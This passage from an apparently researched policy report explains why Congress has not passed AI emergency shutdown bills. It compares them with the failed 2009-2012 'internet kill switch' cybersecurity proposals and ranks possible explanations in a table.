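The administration then turned to voluntary agreements. In mid-September Johnson said he and Trump were summoning AI leaders to the White House. On September 29 Trump and leading companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Reuters reported on December 3 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

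Outside audits are also one of the FRONTIER Act's main requirements, so the accord gives members who support audits a reason to wait. But it doesn't replace the emergency section. A safety team or an auditor can recommend turning off a model, but the accord doesn't give an official the power to require it if the company refuses.

A president who believes that existing law already works would probably see the FRONTIER Act as a bad trade. The bill would give the administration a clearer power to stop a model, including one that a company uses only internally. In return, officials would have to accept deadlines, hearings and reports to Congress, and they could no longer use other legal routes when acting to prevent a catastrophe.

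Even some supporters of legislation feel less urgency when officials are already acting. Senator Hawley, whose bill with Blumenthal would create a federal testing programme, told Roll Call he was glad that the administration was doing some of this informally. He wanted "a little more process around it" so that the work would continue. Bullock, by contrast, thinks this improvised action makes a statute more urgent.

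### The internet kill switch

Distrust of whoever would hold the power damaged an earlier, similar proposal. In April 2009 Senators Jay Rockefeller, a West Virginia Democrat, and Olympia Snowe, a Maine Republican, introduced the Cybersecurity Act, S. 773. Its original text would have let the president declare a cybersecurity emergency and restrict or shut down internet traffic to compromised government networks and critical infrastructure, with no time limit.

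Senators Joe Lieberman, Susan Collins and Tom Carper introduced a more detailed bill, S. 3480, in June 2010. It would have let the president order emergency measures for critical infrastructure for 30 days and extend them in 30-day periods. A committee amendment required Congress to approve any extension beyond 120 days. Revised versions of both bills passed committee in 2010, but neither reached a vote in the full Senate.

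Critics called the power an "internet kill switch". Civil-liberties groups, including the American Civil Liberties Union, feared a president could use it to cut off lawful communication. The sponsors replied that the Communications Act of 1934 already let a president close wire communications during a war or threat of war, and that their bill would be more precise. Supporters of an AI emergency law now make much the same argument about export controls.

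In January 2011, Egypt's government cut off most of the country's internet access during mass protests, giving the bill's critics a vivid example. Lieberman, Collins and Carper reintroduced the bill the next month as the Cybersecurity and Internet Freedom Act. This version let companies challenge some decisions in court and expressly denied the president any authority to shut down the internet, but it didn't pass either.

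The sponsors left the emergency power out of their 2012 cybersecurity bill, but it still failed. In August it got 52 of the 60 votes it needed to advance, after business groups had objected to its security standards. In 2015 Congress passed a law that encourages companies to voluntarily share information about cyber threats. The June 2026 AI draft would have renewed that law.

The name and the fear behind it clearly hurt the earlier bills, but the 2012 defeat suggests that they would have failed even without the power. They also failed despite having time limits. The FRONTIER Act's periods of 45 and 90 days are comparable to those in S. 3480, except that S. 3480 would eventually have required a vote of Congress. An AI order affects one company's models, while an internet shutdown would affect speech and business of every kind. That difference shrinks as more people depend on a few models.

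Distrust appears more often in commentary from 2026 than in lawmakers' own explanations for the delay. Trahan tried to address it in September by saying that her bill would put AI safety in the Commerce Department "out in the open where the public can see it". She, Lieu and the other Democratic sponsors were willing to give the power to a member of Trump's cabinet.

### How the explanations rank

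The table lists the best-supported explanation first. Evidence counts for more when it comes from someone who can block a bill, or when it shows a difference between the bills that advanced and those that didn't.

| Explanation | Strongest evidence against it | What a new crisis would probably do |
|---|---|---|
| Republican leaders doubt the danger or prefer self-regulation | Republicans sponsor both House bills | Remove it, if a model clearly caused deaths or huge losses |
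| The executive already has other means | Older laws reach internal models poorly | Strengthen it, unless those means failed in public |
| Congress can't agree on preemption | The AI Kill Switch Act is stuck without that dispute | Let Congress set the dispute aside |
| Time is short | Congress passed a major permitting law | Remove it |
| Members distrust whoever would hold the power | Democrats sponsor both bills | Weaken it, or worsen it if officials overreacted |
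| Companies lobby and spend against it | Developers disagree, and the industry lost twice on preemption | Weaken it for a while |
| Committees divide the subject | The Science Committee approved an AI bill in a week | Remove it |

The leaders' doubts rank first because Johnson and Trump stated them openly and either man could block a bill. Those doubts also help explain the lack of time, since leaders make time for bills they want. The executive's other powers rank second because Trump cited them himself and the events of June showed that they could work. Preemption ranks lower because it applies to only one of the two emergency bills, although it has a longer record of defeating AI legislation.

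Congress can act quickly after an attack. President George W. Bush signed the authorisation to use military force a week after September 11, 2001, and the Patriot Act after 45 days. After a comparable AI disaster, the congressional schedule and committees would hardly delay a bill. Smaller incidents may not lead Congress to act, because companies can contain them and leaders can still call the danger exaggerated.

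Officials would still have to handle the first days of a disaster under existing law. If an old statute seemed to work, Congress might see no need for a new one. Congress would face more pressure to pass one if a court blocked the government's order, or if the dangerous model were running inside a laboratory where export law had little effect.

A law written in those conditions could be worse than either House bill. The 2001 authorisation was only a few paragraphs long and had no end date, and presidents of both parties relied on it for two decades. Members in a hurry would probably start from existing text, and of the two House bills, only the FRONTIER Act provides for orders that expire.
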